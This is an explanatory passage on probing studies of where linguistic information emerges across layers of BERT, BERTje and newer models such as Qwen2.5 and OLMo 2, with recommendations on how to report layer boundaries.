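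The order of the tasks roughly matched the pipeline in both models. The mixing weights peaked earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje on every task. De Vries and colleagues point out that these peaks aren't directly comparable to Tenney and colleagues' centres of gravity, because the two coincide only when the weights are roughly normally distributed. BERTje's weights often aren't, because its probes also rely heavily on the embedding.

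Sometimes a new layer lowered the single-layer probe's score but raised the cumulative probe's. De Vries and colleagues infer that the layer had replaced some information with new information. Probes on two layers could then have equal accuracy but classify different words correctly.

To check this, they compared the tagging errors of 26 single-layer probes, one for each of 13 layers in the two models. All 26 were right on 85 percent of the test tokens, which left 1,720 tokens that at least one probe got wrong. On these, the curves differed by part of speech:

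- Classes with a fixed membership, such as determiners and pronouns, improved over the first six layers and then mostly held steady.
- Nouns and proper nouns improved quickly and stayed fairly stable, though in BERTje they declined somewhat after their peak.
- Verbs went on improving for longer.
- Adjectives and adverbs got worse in the later layers.

Probes on the lower half of the network more often mistook proper nouns for pronouns or auxiliary verbs, while probes on the upper half more often confused nouns with adjectives. The overall tagging curve, which peaks somewhere in layers 5 to 9, therefore combines the curves for different parts of speech, and a test set with more verbs or fewer adjectives could move the peak.

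These differences apply only to the 1,720 tokens that De Vries and colleagues selected because the probes made mistakes on them. A change of 10 points on these tokens is only about 1.5 points on the full test set, but that is enough to move the peak of a curve that is nearly flat at the top.

*Derivational Probing* finds a similar spread within syntax. In BERT, small structures such as subject noun phrases emerge in lower layers than the links between the main verb and its dependents, so a single layer number for syntax would average over both.

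### The pipeline in newer models

In *Echoes of BERT*, an October 2025 version of their paper, Li and Subramani ran eight English edge-probing tasks on models from BERT to the newer Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. They reported that the pipeline order persists, with early layers capturing syntax, middle layers semantic roles and named entities, and later layers coreference and relations.

They used linear, MLP and random-forest probes (a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees), and summarised depth with the expected layer and the centre of gravity. The abstract gives the order but does not link it to a particular probe or summary.

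Both choices could matter. In BERT-large, relations come late by expected layer but before constituents by centre of gravity, so one would expect a late place for relations only from the first summary. The type of probe also changed the shape of a curve in the August 2025 version of the same paper. Linear and MLP probes predicted inflection about equally well at every depth, while random forests scored between 65 and 90 percent and got worse in later layers. The peak rule would place inflection near the input with a random forest, but would barely favour any layer with the other two probes.

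The April 2026 revision, published at the ACL conference that July, omits the pipeline result. Li and Subramani returned to the original title, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, and to the paper's original focus on lexemes and inflection. The claim that modern models follow the classical pipeline therefore rests on a version that has since been replaced. The claim may well be true, but the published paper doesn't provide the evidence to check whether the order stays the same when the probe changes.

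### What to report with a boundary

A report of a boundary needs enough detail for someone else to find the same layer. For the probe, this means stating its form and size, its regularisation, the number of labelled examples, when training stopped, and whether it read one layer, a mixture of layers, or a layer joined with a baseline.

A paper that uses a threshold to compute the layer should also explain why it chose that value, and one that uses an expected layer should report the total rise in score and how it treated negative gains. In the Dutch named-entity data, accuracy ranged only from 97.9 to 99.1 percent, and dividing by such a small rise would make an expected layer very unstable. Papers should also show the full curve so that readers can apply another rule.

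Repeating the experiment with several seeds shows whether the boundary is stable for one probe, and adding a second, stronger probe shows whether it depends on the choice of probe. For the invented network at the start, a useful report might be: "A linear probe trained on 40,000 sentences first reaches 85 percent at layer 3 in all five runs, and an MLP with 100 hidden units reaches it at layer 0." A reader could tell from this that the property is already available in the embedding and becomes easy for a linear probe to read at layer 3.
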